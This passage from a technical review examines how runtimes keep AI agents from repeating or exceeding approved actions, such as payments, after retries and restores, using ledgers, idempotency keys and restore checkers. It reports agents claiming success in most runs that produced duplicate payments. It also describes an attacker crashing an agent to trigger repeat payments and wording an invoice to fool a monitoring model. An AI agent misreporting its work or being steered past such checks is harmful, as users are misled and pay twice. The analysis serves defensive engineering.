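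The rules must also apply to actions performed through wrappers, which are general-purpose tools that carry out another tool's action. Xu and colleagues wrapped 27 high-risk tools from AgentDojo. Classifiers that relied on tool names or description text accepted all 27. With authenticated descriptions of what each tool does, the system rejected all 27 and still accepted 47 harmless wrapped tools.

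The note on Bob's payment causes a problem whether or not it is part of the payment's identity. If it is, the restored agent will probably word the note differently, and the issuer won't match the payment to the original. If it isn't, the user's approval covers any note. One solution is to have trusted code write the note, for instance from the invoice number. Another is to save the complete call when the executor prepares the slot and, after a crash, resend that call instead of the model's new one.

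CapLease's definition also fits approvals of one exact call better than approvals of any call that meets certain conditions. Because σ contains the complete arguments, an approval of $500 doesn't cover two payments of $250, and the system refuses both. But if a user approves one payment of up to $500 to any supplier on the company's list, no single σ describes that approval, because payments to different suppliers have different identities. To support such approvals, a builder would have to count uses by the confirmation alone, so that any payment that meets the conditions takes a slot. Xu and colleagues don't include this extension in their definition or test it.

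### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat requests by giving 282 high-risk actions to agents from three model families. They made the outcome of each action uncertain in four ways and ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs. The agent requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of the runs.

| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
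|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall figure is the unweighted average of the four, so a company whose services rarely time out should expect a lower figure. It varied less between model families, from 36% to 44%. These requests aren't necessarily mistakes by the model, since retrying after a lost reply is often reasonable, but the software needs to recognise the second attempt as a repeat.

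Restarts, which are most similar to a restore, had the lowest rate, but in the Claude Code experiment every run with a restore produced a duplicate. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so neither figure is a good estimate for any particular product.

A system that tracked only single-use tokens refused the old token on all 4,036 repeat requests but then issued a fresh one each time, while CapLease issued no fresh tokens.

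Xu and colleagues also compared CapLease with existing defences on 282 matched workflows, each of which included an unauthorized first action and an attempt to get a second permission for an approved one. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard allowed every attempt to get a second permission, but Xu and colleagues ran these baselines themselves, and none of the three was designed to count how often an approval takes effect. They were designed to block unauthorized actions, and they did this fairly well. Progent let through 11% of the unauthorized first actions, and PACT and AIRGuard just over 1% each. Counting without an authorization check let through all of them, so an agent that pays bills needs both.

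To test crash recovery, Xu and colleagues killed and restarted the process on 12,000 schedules covering twelve points of failure. No used approval became valid again, and no extra call got through. There were no duplicate effects when the service honoured the key. Duplicates did appear with a service that didn't, as the proof predicts. Because a system could avoid duplicates by refusing every call, they also checked that agents could use what the user had granted. With budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, agents could use the whole budget in all 1,128 legitimate cases.

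The ledger steps took 0.92 milliseconds on average, and 95% of operations finished within 1.41 milliseconds. After a refusal, structured feedback helps the agent replan instead of getting stuck. In a separate set of tests, all 97 harmless requests still succeeded.

The most useful result for a builder may be that CapLease's signed manifests made no difference to replay protection. Xu and colleagues built a second version, Server Ledger, with the same records and three states. Its executor receives only a reference to the record, and the server validates each operation. Server Ledger did as well as CapLease in every replay test. A company that runs a single authorization service can therefore get the same protection from an ordinary database table with a unique index and conditional updates. A manifest is worth the extra work mainly when separate components, perhaps run by different teams,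 need to inspect what an approval covers.

### Signed grants for each operation

Other designs limit repeated use without such a ledger. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, that an agent holding an API key or password can use it any number of times. In its protocol, a separate program called the custodian holds the secret. The agent proposes an operation, the user signs it with a passkey, and the custodian uses the secret to carry it out. The agent sees only the result.

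The proposed operation o includes an expiry time and a number called the multiplicity, which is the budget under another name. It can be 1 for a payment or unlimited for something like reading an inbox. The custodian also supplies a fresh random value r that works once and lasts a few minutes. The user's device signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where the label is a fixed text that marks the purpose of the signature. If anyone changes the amount after the user has signed, the custodian computes a different β and the signature fails. The same passkey operation releases the key that unlocks the stored secret, so the custodian can't reach the secret until the user has signed. When the signed grant arrives, the custodian first crosses off r, even if a later check fails.

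SUDP depends on canonical forms as much as CapLease does. If the device and the custodian encode the same operation differently, the user may authorize something other than what the screen showed. Yu and colleagues therefore require the display to be complete and to run on the user's trusted device.

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, SUDP blocked every attempt to redeem the same grant twice but allowed every re-issue. The re-issue result is open to question because, in the protocol as Yu and colleagues specify it, a new grant needs a new r and a new signature, so the user would have to approve the payment again. Xu and colleagues treat the second grant as covered by the same confirmation. That could happen if software signs for the user, which SUDP permits, but if a person signs with a passkey, the second grant looks more like a second approval.

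Yu and colleagues' security proof assumes that nobody alters the pool of unused values, or the record of a redeemed grant, before the grant expires. They don't include the pool in the custodian's permanently stored state. If a crash wipes it, the custodian rejects any grant whose r it can't find, which is safe but means the user has to sign again. Restoring a snapshot of the custodian's memory would be worse, because a used r could return to the pool, and anyone who had kept a copy of the grant could redeem it again until r expired. The number of uses left on a multi-use grant could also go back up. The custodian, like a ledger, therefore belongs outside the recovery boundary.

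### One-shot tokens for each attempt

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, just before each tool call runs, where the call's data came from and whether the user's request authorizes its effects. An appendix specifies a stricter protocol for distributed systems, in which the verifier issues a single-use token for each accepted call. The token is a cryptographic code computed from the attempt number, the current versions of the agent's state and the policy, and fingerprints of the call and any changes the executor must make to it. The executor accepts each token only once and records its use in a store that survives restarts.

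The executor writes a dispatch record to permanent storage before sending a call, so that the software can recover after a crash. If there is no dispatch record, the call was never sent and the software can safely cancel it. If there is a dispatch record but no receipt, the software marks the outcome as unknown and opens a new attempt with a new number but the same idempotency key. Li and colleagues state that this ensures one-shot use of the token but does not guarantee that the action happens exactly once, which would require support from the service.

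The token limits attempts, so a separate budget check, one of nine checks PACE makes on a call's effects, has to limit how often an approval can be used. The version that Li and colleagues tested could allow a call that failed the budget check if its effects were labelled reversible, stayed internal and left nothing permanent. A correctly labelled payment wouldn't qualify for this exception. That version also lacked the one-shot tokens and the crash recovery, so PACE's good results against prompt injection are not evidence about either.

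### Payment mandates that work once

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, lets an agent pay with a mandate, a signed, time-limited permission for a particular transaction. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that the specification didn't require a check on whether an agent had already used a mandate. An agent that retried, or someone who copied a mandate from a debugging log, could therefore present the mandate again before it expired.

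The proposed remedy is a verifier between the agent and the merchant. Each mandate contains a nonce (a number used only once) and a fingerprint of its context (the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope of the permission). The verifier recomputes the fingerprint from the incoming request and rejects the request if the two don't match. It then adds the nonce to a registry in a single step that fails if the nonce is already there, and forwards the payment only if that step succeeds.

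In simulations with a mock merchant, the verifier stopped every attack, and a baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. Further tests switched off one mechanism at a time. With the nonce alone, the verifier stopped repeats in the same context but not mandates redirected to another context, and with the context check alone, it stopped redirected mandates but not repeats.

Lan and colleagues keep the registry small by letting entries expire after 60 seconds. This is safe as long as each mandate expires no later than its entry. An entry lasts 60 seconds from the mandate's first use, and the mandate lasts 60 seconds from its timestamp. Lan and colleagues also suggest tolerating about five seconds of difference between clocks. If the verifier does this by accepting mandates for five extra seconds, a mandate used immediately would remain valid for five seconds after its entry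 expired. Keeping entries a little longer than mandates prevents this.

If the verifier loses its registry in a crash, every mandate from the last minute becomes usable again. If it crashes after recording the nonce but before forwarding the payment, the mandate counts as used even though the merchant has received nothing, and a legitimate retry fails. The agent then needs a new mandate with a new nonce, so the registry can't link it to the first.

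| Design | What it counts | Where the count is | What survives a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLease and Server Ledger | Uses of one approval for one exact action | A durable ledger | Used slots, unfinished attempts and their keys |
| SUDP | Redemptions of a signed grant, and executions under it | The custodian's pool and grant records | Stored secrets and public keys; Yu and colleagues don't specify this for the counts |
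| PACE's one-shot tokens (specified, not tested) | Attempts to send a call | The executor's durable store and a log | Used tokens, and whether a call may have left |
| Lan and colleagues' AP2 verifier | Uses of one mandate | A registry whose entries expire | Depends on the registry's storage; entries last 60 seconds |

All of these designs treat a new "yes" from the user as new permission, which is right when Bob sends a second bill but wrong when the user is only answering the same question again after a crash. CapLease could most easily be extended to help, because both approvals have the same σ. Before asking, the software could look for earlier records with that σ and tell the user that a $500 payment to Bob is already under way and may have gone through. Xu and colleagues don't describe such a warning, but the ledger already holds the necessary information.

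## Making a repeated tool call harmless at the service

An authorization ledger can make sure every retry of Bob's payment carries the same idempotency key, as CapLease's does. The payment service then determines whether Bob gets $500 or $1,000.

### The uncertain write

Suppose the executor sends the payment and has no answer after 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request. The service may have paid Bob, with only the reply lost. Or the request may be in a queue, and the service will pay Bob in a few minutes. The executor gets the same timeout in all three cases. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, calls them observation-equivalent because any check made before the payment becomes visible also gives the same result in each.

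An error message doesn't always show whether the call took effect either. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a response with status code 500, the general code for a server fault, leaves the outcome unknown because the operation may have taken effect before the fault.

Unlike an agent that receives a timeout, a restored agent may have no record that it tried to pay. In that case, only the prepared slot in the ledger shows that an attempt is unfinished.

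Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a rule for when a retry is justified. Let W be the set of all situations consistent with what the caller has observed and what the service guarantees. The caller may retry if

(the key protects the repeat) or (in every w ∈ W, the first attempt has ended and had no effect).

An empty search for Bob's payment isn't enough, because W still includes the situation in which the request is in a queue.

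### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the caller retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt. A payment through version 1 of Stripe's API, which covers most of Stripe's operations, works as follows.

1. The client chooses a key of up to 255 characters that it won't use for any other payment, and stores it.
2. It sends the payment with the key in a header (a labelled field of the request) named `Idempotency-Key`.
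3. Stripe has no record of the key, so it carries out the payment and saves its response under the key.
4. If the response gets lost, the client sends the same request with the same key. Stripe returns the saved response and doesn't pay again.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and its error guide also cover the less convenient cases.

| What the client sends | What Stripe does (API version 1) |
|---|---|
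| The same key while the first request is still running | Returns a conflict error; the client should wait and retry with that key |
| The same key with different parameters | Returns an error |
| The same key after a 500 error | Returns the saved 500 error again |
| The same key after Stripe has deleted its record | May carry out a new payment |
| A new key | May carry out a new payment |

If the model rewords the note to Bob after a restore and the executor sends the new call with the old key, Stripe returns an error because the parameters don't match. Bob doesn't get a second payment, but the executor can't get the result of the original payment until it resends the original call. This is another reason to save the complete call in advance.

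A client that retries with the same key keeps getting the saved 500 error, even if Stripe has since repaired the failed operation. The client has to look up the payment itself or wait for a webhook. Stripe recommends including a local identifier in the payment's metadata so that the client can match the payment to its own record. In version 2 of the API, Stripe reruns the failed work on a retry and returns an updated response, according to its *API v2 overview*.

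The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is working on a common definition of the header. Its draft of 22 October 2026, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), requires services to publish their rules for keys, including when keys expire. A service may compare whole requests or only selected fields, so a retry with a reworded note could cause an error at one service and pass unnoticed at another. The draft isn't yet a standard, and a client can't assume a service honours the header unless the service's documentation says so.

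Keys also need to be hard to guess. Jena and colleagues warn that an attacker who guesses another client's key might retrieve the response saved under it. They recommend random keys and advise services to look up each key together with the identity of the client that sent it.

### Why the runtime should create the key

Stripe's client libraries can generate keys and retry automatically, but this protects only retries inside one library call. If the process restarts and calls the library again, the library generates a new key. Stripe therefore tells developers whose retries span separate calls or restarts to create and store the key themselves. Re-execution after a restore is such a case, and the key has to be stored outside the recovery boundary.

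The model shouldn't supply the key, because a restored model may write a different one, just as it may write a new transaction reference. In one of Li's test runs, Claude Opus 5.5 used the key "lumen-7.11.2-announce-mastodon" for a post about a software release. If the model left out "announce" the second time, the service would publish a second post. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) likewise concludes from a pilot study that identifiers supplied by the model alone aren't a reliable basis for excluding duplicates.

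Models can also pick the wrong key even when the prompt includes the right one. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI models a timed-out request, its valid key and, in some prompts, an extra, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra used the valid key every time. The test had only four synthetic tasks, with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But an agent's tool log could easily contain a key from another operation, and if trusted code fills in the key, the model can't choose the wrong one.

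The runtime still needs a good way to create keys. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute

k = hash(agent, action type, payload, time bucket),

where the time bucket is the interval in which the request falls. This works for a quick retry of an identical request but is risky after a restore. If the payload includes the note, rewording the note changes the key. So does a restore on the following day, because the time bucket is different. Conversely, two $500 payments that the user wants in the same interval share a key, and the service will drop one of them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* raises a similar concern about services where each call is supposed to add something, since a key based on content could suppress a required write.

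CapLease's key avoids these problems, and a random key would work equally well if the ledger saved it before the request left the machine.

### Why checking first is not enough

Without a key, the agent could look for the payment in Bob's account and pay again only if it isn't there. Li proves that this check can't guarantee a single payment unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

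Suppose the payment request times out at noon. The agent checks the account and finds no payment. It must eventually pay again, because if the network lost the request, Bob won't get his money any other way. Say it does so by 12:10. Now suppose the request is instead in a queue and the service will carry it out at 12:15. Until then, every check gives the same result as if the request were lost, so the agent still pays again by 12:10. When the original payment goes through at 12:15, Bob has $1,000. Waiting longer doesn't remove the problem, because the original request could be delayed longer still.

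In Li's notation, T is the time within which the agent completes the task if the request was lost, λ is the delay before a completed write becomes visible, and δ is the time until the original request takes effect. The agent is certain to produce a duplicate whenever

δ > T + λ.

If the service guarantees that every request takes effect within time Δ or not at all, the agent can wait Δ + λ, check once, and then act safely. According to Li, few APIs document such a limit.

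The proof assumes that the agent must finish the task. An agent that is allowed to leave the payment unresolved can avoid paying twice, but Bob may then go unpaid. It can also ask a person who can check with the service what happened to the request.

Li's second proposition is that keys suffice. Suppose a service carries out at most one request per key and returns the original outcome for repeats, and that a batch interrupted under a key resumes where it stopped. The client then resends the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement. Every copy, including the one in the queue, carries that key, so at most one takes effect. At least one does, because the client keeps resending until one is acknowledged. When the delayed request reaches the front of the queue at 12:15, the service has already used its key and doesn't pay Bob again.

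Real services may meet only some of these conditions. Version 1 of Stripe's API can return the same saved 500 error each time a client resends a request, so the client never receives an acknowledgement. The idempotency key still prevents a duplicate payment while Stripe keeps it, but resending the request can't ensure that any payment is made.

### How often agents produce duplicates

Li built the LIMBO benchmark to measure how agents handle uncertain writes. It has six simulated services, including billing, email and social media, and twelve types of task, such as charging several customers and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO introduces faults at the service, for example by carrying out a write and then returning a timeout. It grades every run against a ledger of the effects that occurred, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

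The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models. Most runs used a minimal agent loop, and others used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are production harnesses (software that runs the agent loop around a model). At first, only the billing service and one social network accepted keys. Li then repeated part of the experiment with keys available for every write that wasn't already safe to repeat. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate. The last two columns cover four models, including a weaker one, so their rates are higher than those of the six frontier models.

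| Fault | Six frontier models, few keys | Four models, few keys | Same four models, keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded, but the reply was lost | 0.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Write succeeded, but the service returned a 500 error | 8% | 21% | 6% |
| Request timed out but was still in flight | 56% | 61% | 9% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 74% | 7% |

The frontier models handled lost replies well because they usually checked before retrying. Checking failed when the original request was still in flight, because the agents found nothing and sent it again. All 123 runs in which an agent waited at least a minute before resending still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using a listing that took a few minutes to show new entries. They waited that long after the error, but the original request took effect 90 seconds after it was sent, so its result appeared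 in the listing later than they expected.

Agents produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check. For writes with no listing, the frontier models asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs with a hidden effect, and 13% of runs ended in a duplicate. With an up-to-date listing, 28% ended in a duplicate. A tool for looking up recent payments can therefore give an agent false confidence.

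When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received an ordinary success message and had no sign of the duplicate. Eight of the nine models had duplicate rates of 74% or 75% for this fault. These rates therefore mostly reflect how many of LIMBO's writes were unprotected, and they would differ for another set of services.

With keys everywhere, the overall duplicate rate for the four models fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, although the only change was a new parameter and its description. Li also examined resends of requests that were still in flight. None of the 432 resends with the original key caused a duplicate, but 68% of the 56 resends whose first attempt had no key did. In two other cases the model changed the key, for instance by adding "-retry1", and both resends caused duplicates. When a small program in the harness attached keys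 automatically, 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicates.

Waiting was a good substitute for keys only when the delay was short and known. When every delayed request took effect after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave 99% success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys and the program that attached them, success was 94% and runs took a minute and a half.

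The agents' reports were little help in finding the damage. In 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced duplicates in the main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Some of these reports were unavoidable, since an agent can't know that the network delivered its request twice. But a user who reads only the final report would have no reason to check Bob's account.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

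LIMBO partly supports the view that duplicates will disappear as models improve. GPT-4.1, the oldest model in the study, produced duplicates in 83% of runs where a check could have revealed the outcome, though it completed only part of the experiment. GPT-6 Astra produced none in such runs. When requests were still in flight, Astra produced duplicates in 25% of runs, compared with 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The confidence intervals are wide, but the difference is large.

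After a timeout and an empty check in one published run, Astra avoided a duplicate by asking the operator instead of posting again. Of the 84 runs in which agents did not resend an in-flight request, 99% ended with exactly one effect. A better model can more often detect that the outcome is unknown, but someone else still has to find out what happened. When the network delivered a request twice, Astra's rate was 74%, the same as that of much weaker models.

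Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. The model accounted for 53% and the service's rules for 30% when an immediate check could settle the outcome, compared with 8% and 81% when it couldn't. The tasks behind these results ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without it, six models' duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 58% to 71%, so agents with ordinary instructions may do worse than the main results suggest.

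The choice of harness made little difference, but its handling of failed requests can matter a great deal. When the harness silently retried failed requests, as many client libraries do, the share of runs that completed the task without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. Another version checked for an earlier effect before allowing a repeat, and notified the model of this check. With that version, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%.

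Better models help, but they can't replace idempotency keys. The service has to accept a key, and the runtime has to store it and attach it to the call without telling the model that it guarantees more than it does. The model's judgement matters most when no key is available and the best action is to stop and ask.

### Saving the checkpoint before or after the payment

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers could avoid keys by choosing the right moment to save a checkpoint. They used 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created or changed resources, and built two versions of each. One version carried out the action and then saved its completion, and the other saved the completion first. They caused a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted every case in which the agent repeated an action or skipped one that had never happened.

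| Type of action | Workflows | Failures when the action came first | Failures when the checkpoint came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Resource change | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| **All** | **96** | **90 (93.8%)** | **93 (96.9%)** |

The rates are high because every failure was placed at the worst possible moment, so they don't measure how often a real agent would crash there. But they show that the order of paying and saving determines only which mistake the agent makes. It may pay Bob twice if it pays before saving, or never pay him if it saves first, because the checkpoint then records a payment that didn't happen.

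CapLease's prepared state avoids this choice, because it records that an attempt has begun, not that it has succeeded.

### What carries over from retries to restores

LIMBO tests retries within a continuous run, where the agent can still see the timeout. A restored agent may have no record of the attempt. Li's first proposition still applies, because forgetting an attempt gives the agent no new information about the original request. The second also applies, provided the key survives the restore.

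The measured rates don't carry over easily to restores. Frontier models rarely duplicated a write after a lost reply because they saw a timeout and checked. A model with no record of the payment has much less reason to check. In the small Claude Code experiment, every run with a restore produced a duplicate. The low rate with keys everywhere also depends on the model being able to copy its first key from the conversation, and a restore may have erased that key.

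A restore can be easier to handle than a retry because more time has passed. If a user restores a run the next morning, the original request is probably no longer in flight, so checking Bob's account is more informative than it was a minute after the timeout. But the key may have expired by then.

### Expired keys, missing keys and new mistakes

Stripe keeps idempotency keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and for 30 days in version 2. Chargebee, a subscription-billing service, recognises a repeat for only 30 minutes. A user can restore a checkpoint older than any of these windows. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), which looks for such errors in payment systems, states that the longest possible delay between two attempts must fit within the lifetime of the key. The paper notes that developers already get this advice, but nothing checks that they follow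 it.

For a restored agent, there may be no longest delay to calculate, because the user can restore at any time. The executor should therefore store the time t₀ of the first attempt in the ledger along with the key. If the service keeps keys for a time R, the executor can resend at time t only if

t + m < t₀ + R,

where m is a margin for the time the new request may spend in flight. After that, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old key or a new one. The client should look up the payment, and contact Stripe's support if it still can't establish what happened.

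Many services accept no keys. In LIMBO's original set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of write that were unsafe to repeat accepted keys, and Li suspects that many real APIs are worse. Some services accept a key but make it optional in the version that agents use. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout system whose ordinary web interface requires a key to complete a purchase. Its interface for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a field for the key, but a request without one is valid. In the paper's formal model, replaying such a request can repeat the payment and the order. The proposed fix makes the key mandatory and ties it to the caller, the checkout session and the contents of the request.

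Developers who control a tool can sometimes make repeated calls harmless without a key. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" twice has the same result as setting it once, whereas adding a comment twice leaves two comments. In LIMBO, the frontier models produced no duplicates with writes like the status change. Refunds were also safe, because the billing service rejected a second refund of the same charge.

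An email can't be made safe this way unless the mail service recognises repeats. When a service doesn't support keys, Mansoor and colleagues suggest checking before each retry, but acknowledge that this leaves a "small window" for duplicates. The window is small only if requests can't stay in flight for long, by Li's first proposition. If the service gives no such limit, the executor should leave the attempt marked as unfinished and ask a person.

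Even a perfect key prevents only repeats of the same action. If a restored agent pays Carol by mistake, the payment is a new operation with its own key, and the service carries it out. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* counts wrong first-time writes and deletions among the harms that an idempotency contract can't address. The policy check can block the payment to Carol if the only approval was for Bob. But if the agent has standing permission to delete old invoices, it may still delete the wrong one after a restore.

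## Choosing between replay, fork and refusal after a restore

A restored agent may repeat an old action or try a new one, so the software between the agent and its tools has to decide how to treat each call after the restore. It can return the stored result of an earlier call (replay), let the agent continue on a separate branch with fresh permission (fork), or refuse the call.

### One restore, three different calls

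In the $500 example, the user approved one payment to Bob, the agent made it under the ID "pay-7f3a", and a restore removed the agent's record of it. The right response depends on what the agent requests next.

Suppose the restored agent asks to pay Bob $500 for the same invoice, this time with the ID "pay-c21e". The agent has already made this payment, so the runtime returns the stored result, with the original reference and date. The agent learns that Bob has his money and continues. It needs no new approval because no money moves.

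Suppose the agent asks to pay Carol $300 instead. The log contains no such payment, so the run has departed from its earlier history. There may be a good reason, since people often restore a run to try something else. The runtime holds the call until someone opens a labelled fork, so that the records show both versions of the run and which one paid Bob. The fork also needs its own authority to pay Carol, because labelling the fork doesn't give the agent permission to spend money.

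Suppose, finally, that the original approval was for one payment of up to $500 to any supplier on the list, and the agent uses it for the payment to Carol. The call meets every condition in the approval, but the agent has already used it to pay Bob, so the runtime refuses.

The runtime should look for a stored result before it checks approvals. The repeated payment to Bob also relies on a used approval, so a runtime that checked approvals first would refuse it, and the agent might then tell the user that Bob's payment had failed. If the ledger shows an attempt without a receipt, there is no result to return, and the executor has to resend the saved call with its key or ask a person.

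Read-only calls can usually run again, and a fresh copy of an invoice may be more useful than the stored one. A new payment that looks like an old one, such as another $500 bill from Bob in June, is harder to handle. As in CapLease, the account and amount aren't enough to tell the two apart, so the comparison also has to include the invoice number or the user's confirmation.

### ACRFence's log and comparing model

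Zheng and colleagues propose a rule of this kind in ACRFence to prevent the duplicate payments seen in their Claude Code experiment. ACRFence would sit between the agent and its tools, for example as an MCP proxy, and keep an effect log of irreversible tool calls. Each entry holds the thread and branch, the tool's name, the arguments, and some context from the operating system. ACRFence collects that context with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, so developers don't have to modify the agent framework.

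After a restore, ACRFence uses a small language model to compare each new call with the log. The model should ignore fields that normally change between runs, such as request numbers and timestamps, and compare fields that express intent, such as the amount and recipient. If the calls are equivalent, ACRFence returns the logged response. If they differ, it blocks the new call, shows the earlier log entry, and requires an explicit fork with a new branch identifier. ACRFence also notifies the agent before it tries to reuse a spent credential.

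A language model can compare calls to an unfamiliar tool without anyone first marking which fields matter. It also runs only after a restore, so ordinary calls don't have to wait for it. But Zheng and colleagues didn't implement ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the model would be wrong or how long it would take. They acknowledge that the model could misclassify calls and that an attacker might learn to evade it.

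If the model mistakes a new payment, such as Bob's June bill, for an old one, Bob goes unpaid and the agent reports success. If it mistakes a repeat for a new payment, ACRFence blocks the call, and the outcome depends on who may open a fork, which the paper doesn't specify. If the agent could open one without new approval, a single wrong verdict would be enough to pay Bob twice. A person who sees the earlier payment next to the new request has a better chance of catching the error.

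Bob may also try to cause that error. In the paper's main scenario, he runs a receipt-confirmation service that the agent calls after paying him. The service returns a malformed response, the agent crashes, the framework restores it automatically, and the agent pays again. Bob can repeat this as often as he likes. To get past ACRFence, he could word his invoice so that the agent writes "second instalment" in the note, which might lead the comparing model to classify the payment as new.

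A fixed comparison of account, amount, currency and invoice number would ignore the note, so it makes sense to write such rules by hand for tools that move money, as CapLease does for its action identities. The language model could handle tools without such rules, and a person would decide on any call it flags as different.

### Durable execution engines

Much of this comparison is unnecessary if the software can resume without calling the agent's model again. Durable execution engines such as Restate and Temporal do this by replaying a program from a record of its earlier steps.

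Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as its example. The developer writes the sequence of steps as ordinary code, called a workflow, and puts any code that interacts with outside systems into separate functions, called activities. The workflow adds up the price, calls an activity to measure the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes, and calls another activity to send the bill. Temporal records each activity's result in a durable log called the Event History.

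If the machine running the workflow crashes during the order, another machine reruns the code from the start with the original input. When the code reaches the distance step, Temporal finds the matching log entry and returns the stored distance without measuring it again. After the last logged step, the code's activities execute normally.

This works only if the code is deterministic, meaning it issues the same commands in the same order whenever it gets the same input. Temporal's example of the problem is a workflow that draws a random number and waits four hours if the number is 50 or more. The first run draws 84 and starts a timer. The replay draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next command doesn't match the log and the replay can't continue. By default, Temporal keeps retrying until someone fixes the code.

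A language model called directly from the workflow would cause the same failure, so Temporal tells developers to put model calls in activities. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* shows an agent whose thinking and tool steps both run as activities. In Bob's case, the log holds the model's original output, including the reference "pay-7f3a". After a crash, the workflow reads that output from the log and requests the same payment. If the crash came after the payment but before Temporal logged the result, Temporal retries the activity with its original arguments. A bank that recognises repeated references won't pay again, and no model has to judge whether two differently worded calls mean the same thing.

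A deliberate reset works differently. According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, it ends the current execution and starts a new one under the same workflow identifier, with a copy of the log up to the chosen point. If that point comes before the payment, the new log omits the payment, so the model runs again and may write "pay-c21e". Mistral AI's similar engine has the same limit, and its *Resetting Workflows* warns that all progress after the reset point "will be lost" and recommends resetting only after fixing the underlying problem.

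A reset in Temporal can carry a used approval into the new run. Temporal can copy signals, which are messages sent to a running workflow, even if they arrived after the reset point. If a developer uses a signal to deliver the user's approval, the new run may begin with the approval but no record of the payment it covered. A durable engine therefore needs a separate authorization ledger.

### Checking a restore before it takes effect

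ACRFence judges one call at a time, after the user has restored the run. By then the agent may be following a plan it can't finish without breaking a rule. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks the whole operation before it takes effect. Zheng also led the work on ACRFence, which uses a language model where this design uses exact rules.

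The checker covers saving a checkpoint and six ways of changing a run. A merge brings two branches back together.

| Operation | What the run contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fork into alternatives | Two branches, only one of which may proceed |
| Fork in parallel | Two branches that must both finish |
| Restore and replace | A copy of the checkpoint's remaining work, in place of the current branch |
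| Restore alongside | The current branch and a copy of the checkpoint's remaining work |
| Merge by selection | One of two alternative branches |
| Merge by joining | Both parallel branches, with any later work waiting for both |

The agent can request one of these operations, but it can't describe its own past to the checker. The trusted runtime takes the past from an execution record that the agent can't change. The record has four parts:

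- the workflow, which lists the possible tool calls, their order, the checkpoints, and the results that the task must keep available;
- the identity of each action, which shows when two calls refer to the same one;
- the progress so far, including every authorization the runtime has given;
- the versions of the policy and rules now in force.

A "result" here is a way the task can finish, such as buying from a particular supplier. It stays required until the agent completes it or the authority that required it signs for its removal.

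### Buying one laptop from two possible suppliers

Zheng and colleagues use the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent reserves the budget (r), saves a checkpoint and gets the school's approval (a). It then asks to fork into two alternatives, supplier L and supplier R, each with a payment (p_L or p_R) followed by a shipment (s). The two payments are different actions, but both shipment calls refer to the same shipment because the school wants only one laptop.

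The school's policy allows the sequences

r a p_L s  and  r a p_R s,

and any beginning of either. It therefore forbids paying both suppliers or paying before the approval. At the fork, the log of authorizations reads r a. Each supplier still has a permitted way to finish, so the checker accepts the fork. The runtime will now allow either payment, and after a payment to L, it will allow L's shipment but not a payment to R.

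If the policy ruled out supplier R, the checker would reject the fork rather than silently turn the requested choice into a purchase from L. The agent also can't make the plan safe by editing the workflow to keep only L. The remaining calls might all be permitted, but the edit would remove an option that the school still required.

Suppose the agent has paid R and wants to restore the checkpoint to compare L. The restored copy of the approval call refers to the approval the school already gave, so the runtime reuses the earlier authorization without asking again. But the log is now r a p_R, and paying L would extend it to r a p_R p_L, which the policy forbids. If the checkpoint includes both suppliers as required results, L has no permitted way to finish, and by the paper's definitions the checker must reject the restore. The run stays as it was, so the agent can still have R's laptop shipped.

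### How the checker reaches its answer

For each result o, the checker lists every order of calls that would complete it. It marks each call as new or as reusing an earlier authorization, and only new calls add to the log. It then keeps the orders that the policy permits, given what the log already contains. Let B₀ be the set of pairs (o, y) where y is a permitted order that completes o.

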